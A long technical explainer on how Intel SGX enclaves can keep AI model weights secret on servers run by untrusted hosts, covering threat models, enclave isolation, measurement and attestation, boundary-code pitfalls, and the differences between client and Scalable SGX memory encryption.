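# Intel SGX enclaves for protecting AI model weights on machines the model owner does not control

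## The problem of running a model on someone else's machine

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions that let a program set up an enclave, a protected region of its own memory. The processor blocks all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing this region. The owner of an AI model can use an enclave to run the model on someone else's computer without giving that person or company a copy of it.

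The model owner needs to protect a file of numbers, the model's weights. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes a neural network as a function f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is the weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs are close to the correct ones. The architecture (the number and type of layers) determines the form of the function. Most layers mainly multiply a table of weights W by a list of input values x, giving y = Wx. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a single consumer disk.

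Anyone who copies the weights file can run the model without its owner, retrain it and pass it on, and the owner cannot recall the copy. The loss is partly commercial, since training the weights took computing power and data, but it can also affect security. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, argued in a conference abstract that models able to catch software flaws before release will give defenders a permanent advantage, and that a leak of the weights would reverse it overnight.

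### Why weights leave the owner's servers

Keeping the weights on the owner's machines and letting users send requests over the network does not always work. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why models end up on machines their owners do not control. Renting cloud servers often costs less than building a data centre. Some services, such as self-driving cars, need answers faster than a distant server can return them. A hospital's rules may also forbid its data to leave the building, so the model has to run there. *Trusted Execution Environments in Protecting Machine Learning Models* (Turtiainen, 2023) adds the case of ships and other vehicles without a stable connection.

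Developers now also let customers run their most capable models on the customers' own machines. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first proprietary frontier model that companies would be able to run on their own premises. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on its own supercomputer, Venado, which is on a classified network. Sambi (2026), a vice-president at Google, presented new ways to run Gemini in a customer's data centre, including one fully disconnected from outside networks.

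These cases show the demand but provide little information about SGX. Venado, for example, has Arm-based Nvidia processors, which do not support SGX. Google's product is more relevant because Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* points customers to training material on protecting weights and prompts with confidential virtual machines and SGX's remote attestation.

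### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encryption protects the weights well when they are on a disk or crossing a network. To run the model, however, the processor needs the actual numbers in a weight matrix W to multiply it by an input x. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data, would avoid this in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require. The program therefore decrypts the weights into working memory, where they stay for as long as the model serves requests.

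On an ordinary machine, whoever runs the operating system can read that memory. Processors have privilege levels, known as rings, which shield the operating system from applications and, with the operating system's help, shield applications from one another. According to lecture slides from Temple University, rings do not protect an application from hostile privileged code. The kernel, the core of the operating system, decides which physical memory belongs to which program and can read all of it. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, has the same power over each virtual machine. An administrator can therefore get the weights without breaking any encryption, because a dump of the program's memory contains them and probably the decryption key as well.

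Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of an encrypted AI service, states that without special hardware the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, which presents an SGX demonstration named AIGovTool, says that a customer can extract shipped weights "with relative ease". Both companies sell protected inference and so have an interest in making this claim, but it follows from how operating systems work.

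Two cheaper defences remain. An owner can obfuscate the model, scrambling its code or structure so that a copy is hard to understand, or rely on contracts and copyright. Turtiainen considers both inadequate because skilled attackers can reverse engineer an obfuscated model, and laws vary by country and do not deter everyone.

### Trusted execution environments and SGX

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected place to run code on a machine whose operator is not trusted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three properties of a TEE. The hardware prevents even the kernel from accessing the TEE's memory. Administrators cannot use debugging features such as breakpoints and traces to follow a program inside it step by step. Through a procedure called attestation, the TEE can also produce a signed statement of what code it is running, which a remote party can check before sending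 any secrets. The weights are still unencrypted while the model runs, but only inside the TEE.

In SGX the TEE is the enclave. *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, an early description by McKeen, Alexandrovich and other Intel engineers, defines it as a protected area in an application's address space. The rest of the application stays outside, as do the kernel, the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Protection begins only after loading, so until then anyone, including the host, can inspect the enclave's code and initial data. Weights included in that data would be exposed to the host, so the enclave has to start without secrets and receive the weights, or the key to them, after the owner has checked the attestation.

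Four parties take part. The *model owner* holds the weights and wants to keep them secret. The *host operator* controls the machine, including its operating system and perhaps its hardware. The *user* sends prompts and reads the answers. Intel makes the processor and vouches for the key used to sign the processor's attestations. One organisation can fill two roles. At Los Alamos, for example, the laboratory runs the machine and its researchers are the users.

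With SGX, the model owner relies on Intel and the code inside the enclave instead of on the host operator. Everything that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold is called the trusted computing base (TCB), and SGX's designers set out to make it small. *Intel SGX Explained*, an independent analysis by Costan and Devadas at MIT, compares SGX with two predecessors. Attestation by the original Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip, covered all the software on a computer. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology narrowed that to the contents of one virtual machine. An SGX enclave needs to contain only the secret data and the code that works on it. In the paper's example of a service that processes confidential medical images, the enclave contains the code that decrypts and analyses the images, while the code that receives and stores the encrypted files stays outside.

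Intel made the SGX design public in 2013 and brought it to PCs in 2015, with the sixth generation of its Core processors. Some entry-level Xeon E server chips had it from 2018. The third generation of Xeon Scalable, Intel's mainstream server line, added it in 2021, around when Intel began to drop SGX from new PC processors.

### Four goals that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of enclaves often promise "security" without saying of what. At least four separate goals are in play:

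- **Secrecy of the weights:** the host operator never obtains the numbers.
- **Integrity of the code:** the program in the enclave is the one the owner approved, and nobody alters it while it runs.
- **Privacy of the prompts:** nobody but the user and the running model sees what the user asks and what comes back.
- **Availability:** the model keeps answering.

SGX aims to protect the secrecy and integrity of whatever is inside an enclave, including the model's weights and the code that runs it. Secrecy depends on integrity, because an altered program could write the weights to disk. An unaltered program can also leak them if it is badly written.

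Prompt privacy has to be designed separately from weight protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat confidential data and confidential models as independent aspects, and a system may offer either or both. If the user's encrypted connection ends at the cloud provider's front-end server, which passes the decrypted prompt to the enclave, the provider can read the prompt even though the weights are as safe as before. On a customer's own server, the host operator and the user are the same organisation, and the concern is that the model owner could see the prompts. The customer may have wanted the model on its premises precisely to prevent that. Because it has to run a program written by the model owner that it cannot see inside during execution, it will want to read the source code first.

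SGX does not guarantee availability. The operating system still allocates processor time and memory, so it can starve or stop an enclave. Cohere likewise acknowledges that the operator can halt or restart the environment of its own service at will, though that service runs on protected virtual machines rather than SGX. This matters less for keeping the weights secret, because switching an enclave off does not in itself reveal them. The model owner may even want a way to disable the enclave, and Mithril Security built AIGovTool so that the enclave refuses requests once it loses contact with the owner's server.

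### Three kinds of host

The attacks an enclave must withstand depend on who operates the host, and above all on whether the operator has physical access to the hardware.

The first adversary is an intruder who has gained administrator rights over the network, or an employee who misuses a remote login. This person controls the kernel and perhaps the hypervisor, so they can read the memory of any ordinary program, load their own drivers, and pause or restart what they like. They cannot open the case, and the machine's rightful operators may notice them and remove their access. McKeen and colleagues mainly had this adversary in mind, since each security property they list protects against software attacks, although they also describe encrypting data that leaves the processor.

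A cloud provider has all of these powers, and it also controls the firmware, the management system that creates and reconfigures machines, and the building, where its technicians can pull a server out of the rack. But it risks losing other customers if it abuses this access, and it can restrict its own staff. Amazon designed its Nitro System to shut operators out entirely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify, though a third party did examine Amazon's. A single dishonest employee or an intruder in the management system is a more likely danger than the company as a whole.

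The customer who owns the server is the hardest case. Nobody supervises this customer, who can spend months on an attack and practise on a second server of the same type. The customer can also refuse firmware updates or install an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and observes or alters the traffic. If the site has no outside connection, the model owner cannot get a fresh attestation from the machine.

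Physical access is a serious concern for models whose theft would be dangerous. The research organisation RAND defined five levels of protection in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the top two meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends TEEs at those two levels where available, and requires that the TEEs protect against physical attack.

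### The argument in five premises

The case for trusting an SGX enclave with model weights comes down to this:

1. Other software on the machine cannot reach the enclave's memory.
2. Nobody can read or usefully alter the data in the memory modules.
3. The owner can verify the code and the processor before sending anything.
4. The weights reach only that code, and stay protected when stored.
5. The approved code does not reveal the weights through its outputs or its behaviour.

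The weights stay secret from the host operator if all five hold, but a failure of any one may expose them.

Access checks and encryption protect the same enclave data in different places. McKeen and colleagues explain that access checks guard the data while it is in the processor's registers and caches. When the data moves out to the memory modules, those checks are no longer enough, because someone could read the wires or the chips directly, so the data must be encrypted.

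Verification is necessary because software can imitate an enclave. SGX emulators have existed since 2014, and a program inside one behaves much as it would in a real enclave, except that the host can read every byte. An owner who sent weights to an emulator would expose them to the host before isolation or memory encryption could protect them. The fourth premise covers how the weights or their key are then delivered, and the copy that stays on the host's disk between runs.

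The approved code can leak information about the weights even when the hardware has no fault. In a linear model, y = w·x + b, with n weights, an input of all zeros returns b, and an input with a single 1 in position i returns w_i + b. An ordinary user can therefore learn every weight exactly with n + 1 queries. Deep networks are harder to copy, but Mo and colleagues describe attackers who collect large numbers of answers and train an imitation on them, a threat that grows as the model gets smaller. An enclave does not prevent this, because it has to answer users' queries. The code's behaviour can also leak information in subtler ways, such as how long a computation takes or which pages of memory it touches, and the host is well placed to observe these.

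Which of SGX's security assumptions are at risk depends on the kind of host. An intruder working over the network cannot attach anything to the memory modules and will look for gaps in isolation or information leaked through the enclave's behaviour, while a customer with physical access to the server can attack the memory itself. Costan and Devadas concluded early on that SGX's guarantees were too limited for a security-conscious developer to rely on it in good conscience for computing on an untrusted party's machine. They were assessing the first version of SGX, before Intel redesigned its memory protection for large servers.

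## Isolation: how the processor keeps other software out of an enclave

The first premise is that other software on the machine cannot access the enclave's memory. On an ordinary computer, the kernel controls memory access through page tables. These translate the addresses a program uses (virtual addresses) into locations in the memory chips (physical addresses), one 4-kilobyte page at a time. SGX leaves the kernel in charge of the page tables but adds a second check, which the processor makes against records that no other software can edit.

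### The protected pages and the record of their owners

Enclave pages sit in the enclave page cache (EPC), a part of memory that the BIOS sets aside when the machine starts. Intel (2023), in the volume of its *Software Developer's Manual* that covers SGX, also describes the enclave page cache map (EPCM), which has exactly one entry for each page loaded in the EPC. An entry records:

- whether the page is in use, and which enclave owns it
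- the page's type (ordinary code and data, or a control structure)
- the one virtual address at which the owner may use the page
- whether the owner may read the page, write to it or execute code from it.

The kernel still decides which enclave gets which free page, but it can change the EPCM only through SGX instructions, which perform their own checks. According to the Linux kernel documentation, EPCM permissions can only add restrictions beyond those in the page tables. For example, if an enclave marks its code read-only, the kernel cannot make that code writable by editing a page table.

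Each enclave also has a fixed range of virtual addresses within the application that contains it. If the enclave uses an address in this range that does not map to an EPC page, the processor raises a fault.

### Building an enclave

An application cannot build its own enclave. It passes the enclave's code and data to the kernel, which builds the enclave using four instructions that can run only in the processor's most privileged ring.

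ECREATE turns a free EPC page into the enclave's control structure, which holds the enclave's address range, attributes and, later, measurement. No software can read or write this page directly. One attribute is a debug flag. When it is on, two other instructions let a debugger read and change the enclave's data. The flag appears in the enclave's attestation report, so a model owner can check it and should send weights only if it is off.

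EADD copies one page from ordinary memory into the EPC and fills in the page's EPCM entry. It fails if the target page is already in use, the address lies outside the enclave's range, or the enclave is already complete. The kernel therefore cannot use EADD to overwrite another enclave's page or insert code into a running enclave. Most pages hold code and data, but at least one is a thread control structure, which fixes the address where a thread may enter the enclave.

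EEXTEND adds the contents of a page to the measurement, 256 bytes at a time. The kernel has to run it 16 times to cover one page, according to Intel's overview of the enclave life cycle.

EINIT completes the enclave. The kernel supplies a developer-signed certificate containing the expected measurement and attributes. The processor checks the signature and compares the expected values with the actual ones, and EINIT fails if anything differs. Code in the enclave can run only after EINIT succeeds, and from then on EADD and EEXTEND no longer work on that enclave.

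In the original design, EINIT also needed a token from a launch enclave signed by Intel, so Intel had a say in which enclaves could run. According to Gramine, an open-source project for running ordinary programs in enclaves, a later processor feature called flexible launch control lets the machine use a launch enclave from someone other than Intel.

Newer processors can also add memory to a finished enclave, which helps a program that needs a large buffer for weights. The kernel adds a page with EAUG, which fills it with zeros, so the kernel cannot choose the page's initial contents. The enclave cannot use the page until its own code accepts it with EACCEPT.

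### Entering, interrupting and leaving

The application enters the enclave with EENTER, naming a thread control structure that no other thread is using. The processor discards its cached address translations, switches to enclave mode and jumps to the address in the control structure. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) explains that if the application could choose this address, a malicious one could jump past the enclave's security checks. In an inference program, it might skip the check on a user's authorisation and go straight to the code that handles decrypted weights. Outside debug mode, the processor also makes the whole visit to the enclave look like a single instruction, so a debugger cannot step through it.

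A timer or a network card may interrupt the processor in the middle of a matrix multiplication, when its registers contain weights. Normally, the kernel's interrupt handler could read those registers. In enclave mode, the processor first saves them to a page inside the enclave and replaces them with fixed values, mostly zeros, before leaving enclave mode and starting the handler. Intel calls this an asynchronous enclave exit. Afterwards, the application runs ERESUME, and the processor restores the saved registers and continues from the same point.

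One such interruption is a page fault, which occurs when the enclave uses a page that the page tables do not currently make available. The kernel must identify the page to supply it, so the processor reports the address but clears the last 12 bits, which give the position within the page. A record of the pages reported can still be revealing, as a later section explains.

When the enclave exits voluntarily with EEXIT, the processor does not clear the registers, so the enclave's own code must erase any secrets first. This is easy to overlook, and the registers can hold a nontrivial number of weights. A server processor with 32 vector registers of 64 bytes each has room for 1,024 two-byte weights.

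The processor also discards cached address translations when execution leaves the enclave. *Securing Application with Software Partitioning* (2017) explains that outside software could otherwise use them to reach the enclave's memory. When the enclave is no longer needed, the kernel frees its pages with EREMOVE. A later enclave cannot read old weights from them, because EADD overwrites the entire page and EAUG fills it with zeros.

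### What happens when someone else tries to read the weights

Suppose an enclave stores part of a weight matrix at virtual address A, which maps to EPC page P. The host operator wants to read the weights.

The kernel's simplest way to try to read page P is to map it into its own address space. The processor is not in enclave mode during this access, so it alters the result. Intel leaves the details to each processor design. A read may return all ones or encrypted data, and a write may have no effect or cause a hardware error later. The same happens when the application around the enclave tries to access the page. A memory dump that would expose an ordinary program's weights therefore contains no usable copy of the enclave's weights.

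The kernel can also try to mislead the enclave by changing which memory address A maps to. If A maps to ordinary memory that the attacker has prepared, the processor raises a fault, because addresses in the enclave's range must map to the EPC. The kernel could instead try to rearrange the enclave's code and data without changing their contents. For example, it might map A to a page of zeros in the same enclave, instead of the page of current settings, to switch off a check. The processor blocks this too, because each page's EPCM entry records the only virtual address at which the enclave may use that page.

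A hypervisor controls another layer of page tables below the kernel's and can try the same tricks. It gets the same results, because the processor checks the EPCM after all address translation is complete.

A disk controller or graphics card can read memory without going through a program on the processor. According to *On Making Emerging Trusted Execution Environments Accessible to Developers* (2015), SGX treats such a read of an enclave page as a reference to nonexistent memory. This protects the weights from a hostile device, but also prevents a legitimate graphics card from fetching them from the enclave to speed up the model.

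The host operator could write its own enclave and map page P into it. When that enclave tries to read the page, the processor is in enclave mode, but the page's EPCM entry lists a different enclave as the owner, so the read causes a fault.

When the EPC is full, the kernel may need to move pages out of it. It does this with the EWB instruction, which encrypts the page, adds a code that reveals any alteration, and keeps a version number in the EPC. The kernel receives only the encrypted copy. The processor accepts the page back only if the data is intact and the version is the latest, so the kernel cannot restore an older copy.

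If the processor behaves as designed, these checks keep ordinary software out of the enclave, even software with full administrator rights. Intel warns in its manual that its products may contain errors that make them deviate from the published specification. In 2022 researchers disclosed such an error in several generations of Intel processors, including third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors. An administrator could read certain registers of the interrupt controller and receive leftover data from the caches, some of it from enclaves. An owner therefore needs to know which program the processor is running and whether it has current microcode, the updatable code inside the chip, and can check both through attestation.

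### How the measurement identifies the program

Isolation protects whatever is in the enclave, even a program that the host has altered to copy the weights to disk. The owner uses the measurement to tell the approved program from any other.

Intel's name for it is MRENCLAVE, and it is a 256-bit value that the processor computes with the hash function SHA-256. The function takes its input in blocks of 64 bytes and keeps a running state. If h is the state and m the next block, each step computes

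h_i = f(h_{i−1}, m_i)

where f is a fixed mixing function. The final state depends on every block and on their order.

Each of the four instructions that build an enclave contributes to its hash. ECREATE sets the starting state and adds a first block, which begins with the instruction's encoded name (*MAGE*, 2020). EADD adds one block per page: 8 bytes for the name "EADD", 8 bytes for the page's distance from the start of the enclave, and 48 bytes for its type and permissions. EEXTEND adds a description of which 256-byte piece it is measuring, then the piece itself. EINIT finishes the hash and locks the result. For a 40-megabyte inference program, which fills 10,240 pages, the kernel runs EEXTEND 163,840 times.

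Suppose the host wants to disable a check that stops this program from sending weights outside. On Intel processors, a common form of the instruction "jump if equal" begins with the hexadecimal byte 74, and "jump if not equal" begins with 75, so changing that one byte reverses the check. It also changes one of the 163,840 pieces, and therefore the hash's running state at that point and in every later step. Two programs can in principle have the same 256-bit hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second program that matches a given one.

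Making a code page writable changes the enclave's measurement even if the host leaves the page's bytes alone, because the EADD block includes the page's permissions. Moving a page or loading the pages in a different order also changes the measurement. The enclave's absolute position in memory has no effect, because EADD records only each page's offset from the start of the enclave. The owner can therefore compute the expected measurement once, on its own machine, and compare it with the value from any server.

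If the host tries to start the altered program with the developer's certificate, EINIT fails because the measurements differ. But the host can write a new certificate and sign it with its own key. EINIT checks the signature against the public key in the certificate itself, so a host that also controls the launch enclave can run the altered program with the same isolation as the original. SGX's code integrity guarantee is only that altered code cannot pass as the approved code. The host cannot give the altered program the original's measurement, because no software can write to that field, so the owner sees the wrong value during attestation and sends nothing.

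The developer can also weaken the measurement by accident. According to the manual, EEXTEND is optional for each page, although Intel's short overview says EINIT ensures that "only measured code has enclave access". If a developer skips EEXTEND for a page, for instance to load a large empty work area faster, the measurement covers the page's position and permissions but not its contents, so the host can put anything there. The enclave's code must then clear the page before relying on it.

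The measurement also does not cover anything that enters the enclave after EINIT, so weights, configuration files and scripts that the program loads later can change without affecting the measurement. The approved program has to check them itself, for example by comparing their hash with a value built into its code.

### The host can read everything it loads

The host can read the program file on its disk and the pages that EADD copies, so encrypting the weights in that file helps only if the key is somewhere else. A skilled reader can find a key hidden among the program's constants by following the decryption code. The key must instead come from outside, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and only after EINIT and attestation, as *Confidential Inference via Ternary Model Partitioning* (2018) describes.

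The same rule applies to an inference program that contains trade secrets. The owner could start with a small, public loader that fetches the secret code in encrypted form, but the customer could then no longer read the full program before running it.

### The host can stop the enclave at any time

The kernel must keep control over processor time and memory, or one faulty enclave could block the whole machine. SGX prevents EREMOVE from taking pages from an enclave while a thread is running inside it, but the kernel can get around this by interrupting the threads first.

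Stopping an enclave usually destroys what it holds. According to Intel's software development kit documentation, the processor picks a new memory encryption key at every power cycle, including sleep and hibernation. If the host puts the machine to sleep, even briefly, the decrypted weights become unreadable to everyone, and the enclave has to restart and again obtain the key that decrypts the weights.

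The host controls scheduling, and the enclave also has no reliable clock. Enclaves on newer machines can read the processor's time counter, but Intel warns that outside software can influence its value. An owner therefore cannot rely on the counter alone to make the model stop working on a certain date. The host can also interrupt the enclave without limit, which makes it easier to monitor which pages the program uses.

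### The approved code can give the weights away

The processor checks whether a read comes from inside the enclave, but not whether the read is intended. Code in the enclave can access both the enclave's own memory and the unprotected memory of the surrounding application. It needs access to the application's memory to collect prompts and return answers, and errors in these exchanges are dangerous.

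An enclave function might take from the application the address of a prompt, its length, and the address where the answer should go. Suppose the developer has also included a test option that returns the prompt unchanged. A malicious application could use this option and pass the address of the weights instead of the address of text in ordinary memory. The enclave would then read its own weights as if they were a prompt and copy them out. Every access would pass the EPCM checks because it came from the approved code in the right enclave. The host could collect the whole model by repeating the call with different addresses.

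To prevent this, the function must confirm that the whole input lies outside the enclave. It must then copy the input, including the length, into the enclave before using it. If it checks the length in ordinary memory and reads it again later, the host can change the length in between. A length of 200 bytes at the check might become 200,000 bytes by the time the function copies the prompt, and the copy would overwrite other enclave data.

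Enclave code must check replies from the operating system just as carefully. A program that asks the kernel for memory normally trusts the address it receives. A hostile kernel can return an address inside the enclave that already holds important data, and the program will then overwrite that data. Most existing software does not check for this, because on an ordinary machine a hostile kernel could do anything to the program anyway.

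Neither isolation nor the measurement protects against such bugs, since a flawed program still has a valid measurement. Intel also leaves side-channel protection to the developer, and its documentation says SGX is not designed to handle side channels. Even if the first premise holds, the weights can leak if the fifth premise, that the approved code does not reveal them, is false.

### Small enclaves and library operating systems

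Less code in an enclave leaves fewer places for such a bug. Intel's developer kit encourages splitting an application into an untrusted part, which loads the enclave and passes calls in and out, and a trusted part, which runs inside. For a small model, the trusted part could consist of the decryption code, the matrix arithmetic and a secure connection to the owner. The file and networking code would stay outside and handle only encrypted data. The application might need just two functions, one to deliver the key and one to answer a prompt, and a reviewer could check every value that crosses the boundary.

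Most AI software is not written as a small enclave. A typical inference program uses Python, a framework such as PyTorch and many supporting libraries, all of which need an operating system. They open files, start threads and request memory through system calls, instructions that hand control to the kernel. These instructions cause a fault inside an enclave, so an unmodified program stops almost at once. Rewriting it as a small enclave takes considerable work, some of which developers may have to repeat whenever the model's architecture changes.

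A library operating system avoids the rewriting by providing the functions that the kernel normally would, in a layer of code that runs inside the enclave with the program. Gramine does this for Linux programs. When the program tries to open a file, Gramine receives the request, handles what it can inside the enclave, and sends the rest to the host. It can then check or decrypt what the host returns before passing it to the program. The developer writes a configuration file, the manifest, which lists the files that the program may use and their hashes. Because the processor measures the manifest, the measurement indirectly covers Python scripts and libraries that load after EINIT.

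Gramine makes the trusted computing base much larger, because Gramine itself, the standard C library, the Python interpreter, the framework and all its dependencies run with full access to the decrypted weights. A memory error in any of them could expose the model, even in code for features that the model never uses. The manifest is another possible source of mistakes, since it can permit files without a hash, which the host can replace freely. If an owner allows a whole directory of scripts in this way, the host can choose part of the program and the measurement will still look correct.

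The size of an enclave's code is only a rough guide to its risk. The boundary code of a hand-written enclave is difficult to get right, and a small team may make errors with addresses and lengths that the maintainers of a widely used library operating system have already found and fixed. For a small model that rarely changes, the hand-written enclave is still the better choice, because one careful review can cover all of it. A large language model that depends on a big framework will in practice need a library operating system, and its owner then has to keep every component up to date. Each update changes the enclave's measurement, so the owner must also approve the new value.

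The trusted base can also include software beneath the enclave. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TEEVisor, which lets SGX programs run inside a protected virtual machine. TEEVisor keeps the sequence of ECREATE, EADD, EEXTEND and EINIT, but privileged software in the virtual machine performs these steps instead of SGX hardware. A program built for SGX can keep its structure, but its isolation then depends on that software as well as on the processor.

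## Memory encryption: secrecy, integrity and freshness

The access checks do not cover data in the memory modules. The second premise, that nobody can read or usefully alter that data, therefore depends on encryption. Intel has built this encryption very differently for PCs (client SGX) and large servers (Scalable SGX).

### Three guarantees and what each one stops

Suppose an inference enclave keeps a count of how many more answers a customer may request. The count is 500 in the morning and 0 by the evening. An attacker with access to the memory modules can try three things:

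- **Read the count.** Memory has *secrecy* if the stored data tells the attacker nothing about the value.
- **Change the count.** Memory has *integrity* if the processor notices that someone has altered the stored data.
- **Put back the morning's count.** The attacker copies the encrypted 500 in the morning and writes the copy over the encrypted 0 in the evening. Memory has *freshness* if the processor accepts only the latest version it wrote. Engineers call this attack a replay.

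Encryption provides only secrecy. For integrity, the processor can compute a tag (a message authentication code, or MAC) from the data and a secret key, and store it next to the data. A tag does not stop an attacker from replaying old data with its old tag, because both were genuine when the processor wrote them.

The owner of the weights needs more than secrecy, even though weights rarely change once loaded, because the enclave's code is in the same memory. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes an attacker who loads a forged enclave and records its encrypted code, then loads the genuine enclave and replaces part of it with the recording. The forged code runs while the processor reports the genuine enclave's measurement, so the owner would send the weights' decryption key to the attacker's program.

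### The encryption engine in client SGX

Gueron, who worked at Intel, describes a hardware unit attached to the memory controller, the part of the processor that reads and writes the memory modules. The unit handles data in 64-byte cache lines, and its keys never leave the chip.

Each line has a 56-bit version counter, which advances with every write. To encrypt a line, the engine splits it into four 16-byte blocks P_0 to P_3 and computes

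C_j = P_j ⊕ AES_K(address, j, version)

AES is a standard cipher, K is the secret key, and ⊕ (exclusive or) combines two strings bit by bit. The engine decrypts by applying ⊕ with the same value again, which restores the original. If the enclave writes 500 to the same address twice, the two ciphertexts look unrelated because the version differs.

The engine also computes a 56-bit tag for the line:

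T = h(C) ⊕ f(address, version)

Both h and f use secret keys, so an attacker who alters C has to guess the matching tag, with a 1 in 2^56 chance of success. The attacker gets only one guess per restart. When a tag does not match, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, which hangs the machine, and the keys are different after a restart. Gueron calculates that a successful forgery would take about two million years on average, even if each restart took only a millisecond.

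There are too many version counters to keep on the chip, so they are stored in the memory modules too. An attacker could therefore restore an old line together with its old tag and version, and all three would match. The engine prevents this with a tree. It packs eight version counters into one line with a tag that depends on another counter one level up. This pattern repeats at each level until it reaches the top counters. Those are in 4 KB of storage on the chip, where the attacker cannot change them. People often call this a hash tree or Merkle tree, although Gueron's design uses counters and keyed tags instead of plain hashes.

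A small tree shows how the engine detects a replay. In the morning, a memory line holds 500 and its version is 7. The counter above it, also in memory, is 20, and the counter on the chip is 90. By the evening, the line holds 0, its version is 507, the counter above it is 903 and the chip counter is 4,100. The attacker restores everything in memory to its morning state: the 500, its tag, version 7, counter 20 and the tags that protect them. The tag on the line with counter 20 was correct only for a chip counter of 90. The engine computes the tag with 4,100, gets a different result and stops the machine. However much memory the attacker restores, at least one tag has to match the counter on the chip, which the attacker can't change.

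The engine does not hide the traffic itself. Someone watching the wires still sees which addresses the processor writes to and when.

### Why the protected memory stayed small

The integrity tree takes up part of the protected memory. In the default 128 MB region, Gueron's layout leaves 96 MB for enclaves, enough for about 50 million two-byte weights. Tags, counters and alignment gaps fill the rest.

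Memory encryption also slows memory access. To read and verify one line, the engine may have to fetch six lines from memory: the data, its tag, its version and three levels of counters. A small counter cache cuts this to two when it already holds the version. Gueron tested a program that plays Go on ten inputs and found slowdowns of 2.2% to 14%, with an average of 5.5%. This was a mild test, because the enclave fitted entirely into protected memory and did no input or output. A language model reads nearly all its weights for each word it produces, so it depends more heavily on memory speed than the Go program does, though neighbouring weights would share counter lines and so need fewer extra fetches.

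Both costs grow with the size of the memory. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a design paper that Intel first released in 2021, describes two ways to enlarge the protected region. Intel could store more top-level counters on the chip, which increases capacity only in proportion, or add levels to the tree, each of which multiplies capacity by eight but adds another possible memory read. By Gueron's proportions, protecting 512 GB of enclave memory with the same number of levels would require about 16 MB of on-chip storage for the top of the tree. Keeping on-chip storage at 4 KB would require four more levels, and in the worst case a read would fetch ten lines instead of six. Either way, tags, counters and gaps would take up about 170 GB of additional memory.

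Intel never built such a tree. It limited this design to 256 MB, shared by all enclaves on the machine, according to Wilke (2025) in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*. *SecScale* (2024), a research proposal for server enclaves, gives the same limit and says that above it the hardware overheads outweighed the benefits.

### AES-XTS: encryption without counters

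For Scalable SGX, Intel removed the tree, the version counters and, in the basic design, the tags. What remains is a standard method named AES-XTS, which Intel's newer server processors can also use to encrypt the rest of the memory. In outline, the ciphertext is

C = E(K, a, P)

where K is the key, a the physical address and P a 16-byte block of data. The engine first encrypts the address with a second key to get a mask T, known as the tweak. It then computes C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T. The result depends on nothing else, so equal data at an equal address always gives equal ciphertext until the key changes. This is deterministic encryption.

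The table below follows the customer's count through a day, with made-up ciphertexts shortened to two characters.

| Event | Address | Data | Client SGX | Scalable SGX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | A | 500 | 3D | 7C |
| Evening | A | 0 | B1 | 21 |
| Owner renews the allowance | A | 500 | 96 | 7C |
| Enclave copies the count elsewhere | B | 500 | 0E | E8 |

With Scalable SGX, an observer who sees 7C at address A for the second time knows that the count is back to its morning value. If the observer also knows that this value was 500, they know the count is 500 again. Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026) describes how a physical attacker can build a dictionary of such ciphertexts and their meanings for each 16-byte block of a cache line.

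The replay now works too. In the evening, the attacker writes 7C over 21 at address A. The processor decrypts it to 500 and cannot detect the change, because 7C is exactly what it would have written for 500. Moving E8 from B to A fails because the mask for A is different, so E8 decrypts to garbage. Changing 21 to a value that the processor never wrote at A also produces garbage. The attacker cannot choose the result, but without tags the processor cannot detect the change. Garbage can still be useful to an attacker, and Wilke recounts an experiment on AMD's memory encryption in which researchers used errors of this kind for a known attack on RSA, a widely used public-key cipher.

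AES-XTS protects well against an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once. In a cold boot attack, for instance, someone cools the memory modules so that they keep their contents without power, then reads them in another computer. The attacker gets one encrypted snapshot but not the key.

The weights are a poor target for a dictionary attack because each block contains eight two-byte weights, the enclave normally writes it only once, and the attacker would have to guess all eight at once to confirm a match. If the owner loads a fine-tuned version of the model at the same addresses, an observer can see which groups of eight have changed, but not their values. Cryptographic keys and small variables that the program rewrites many times are far more exposed.

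Replay is the greater danger to the weights because, without freshness, secrecy can fail too. Johnson and colleagues point out that SGX encrypts all enclaves on a machine with the same key and relies on access checks to keep them apart. Suppose an attacker records the ciphertext of a page of weights at physical address P. Later the kernel, which the attacker also controls, assigns P to an enclave that the attacker wrote. If the attacker can put the recorded ciphertext back at P, the processor will decrypt it for the attacker's enclave. Every access check passes, because the enclave is reading its own memory. The attacker has to be able to write to the memory modules from outside the processor, but does not need to break AES or know the key.

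### What still protects the memory from software

The old engine also stopped several software attacks that Johnson and colleagues had to block in other ways in Scalable SGX. An attacker could restart the machine without SGX and read what was left in memory. Scalable SGX encrypts enclave memory with a separate key, so ordinary software cannot decrypt this data. An attacker could also change the settings of the memory modules to stop writes from taking effect. The firmware prevents this by locking the settings before it enables SGX.

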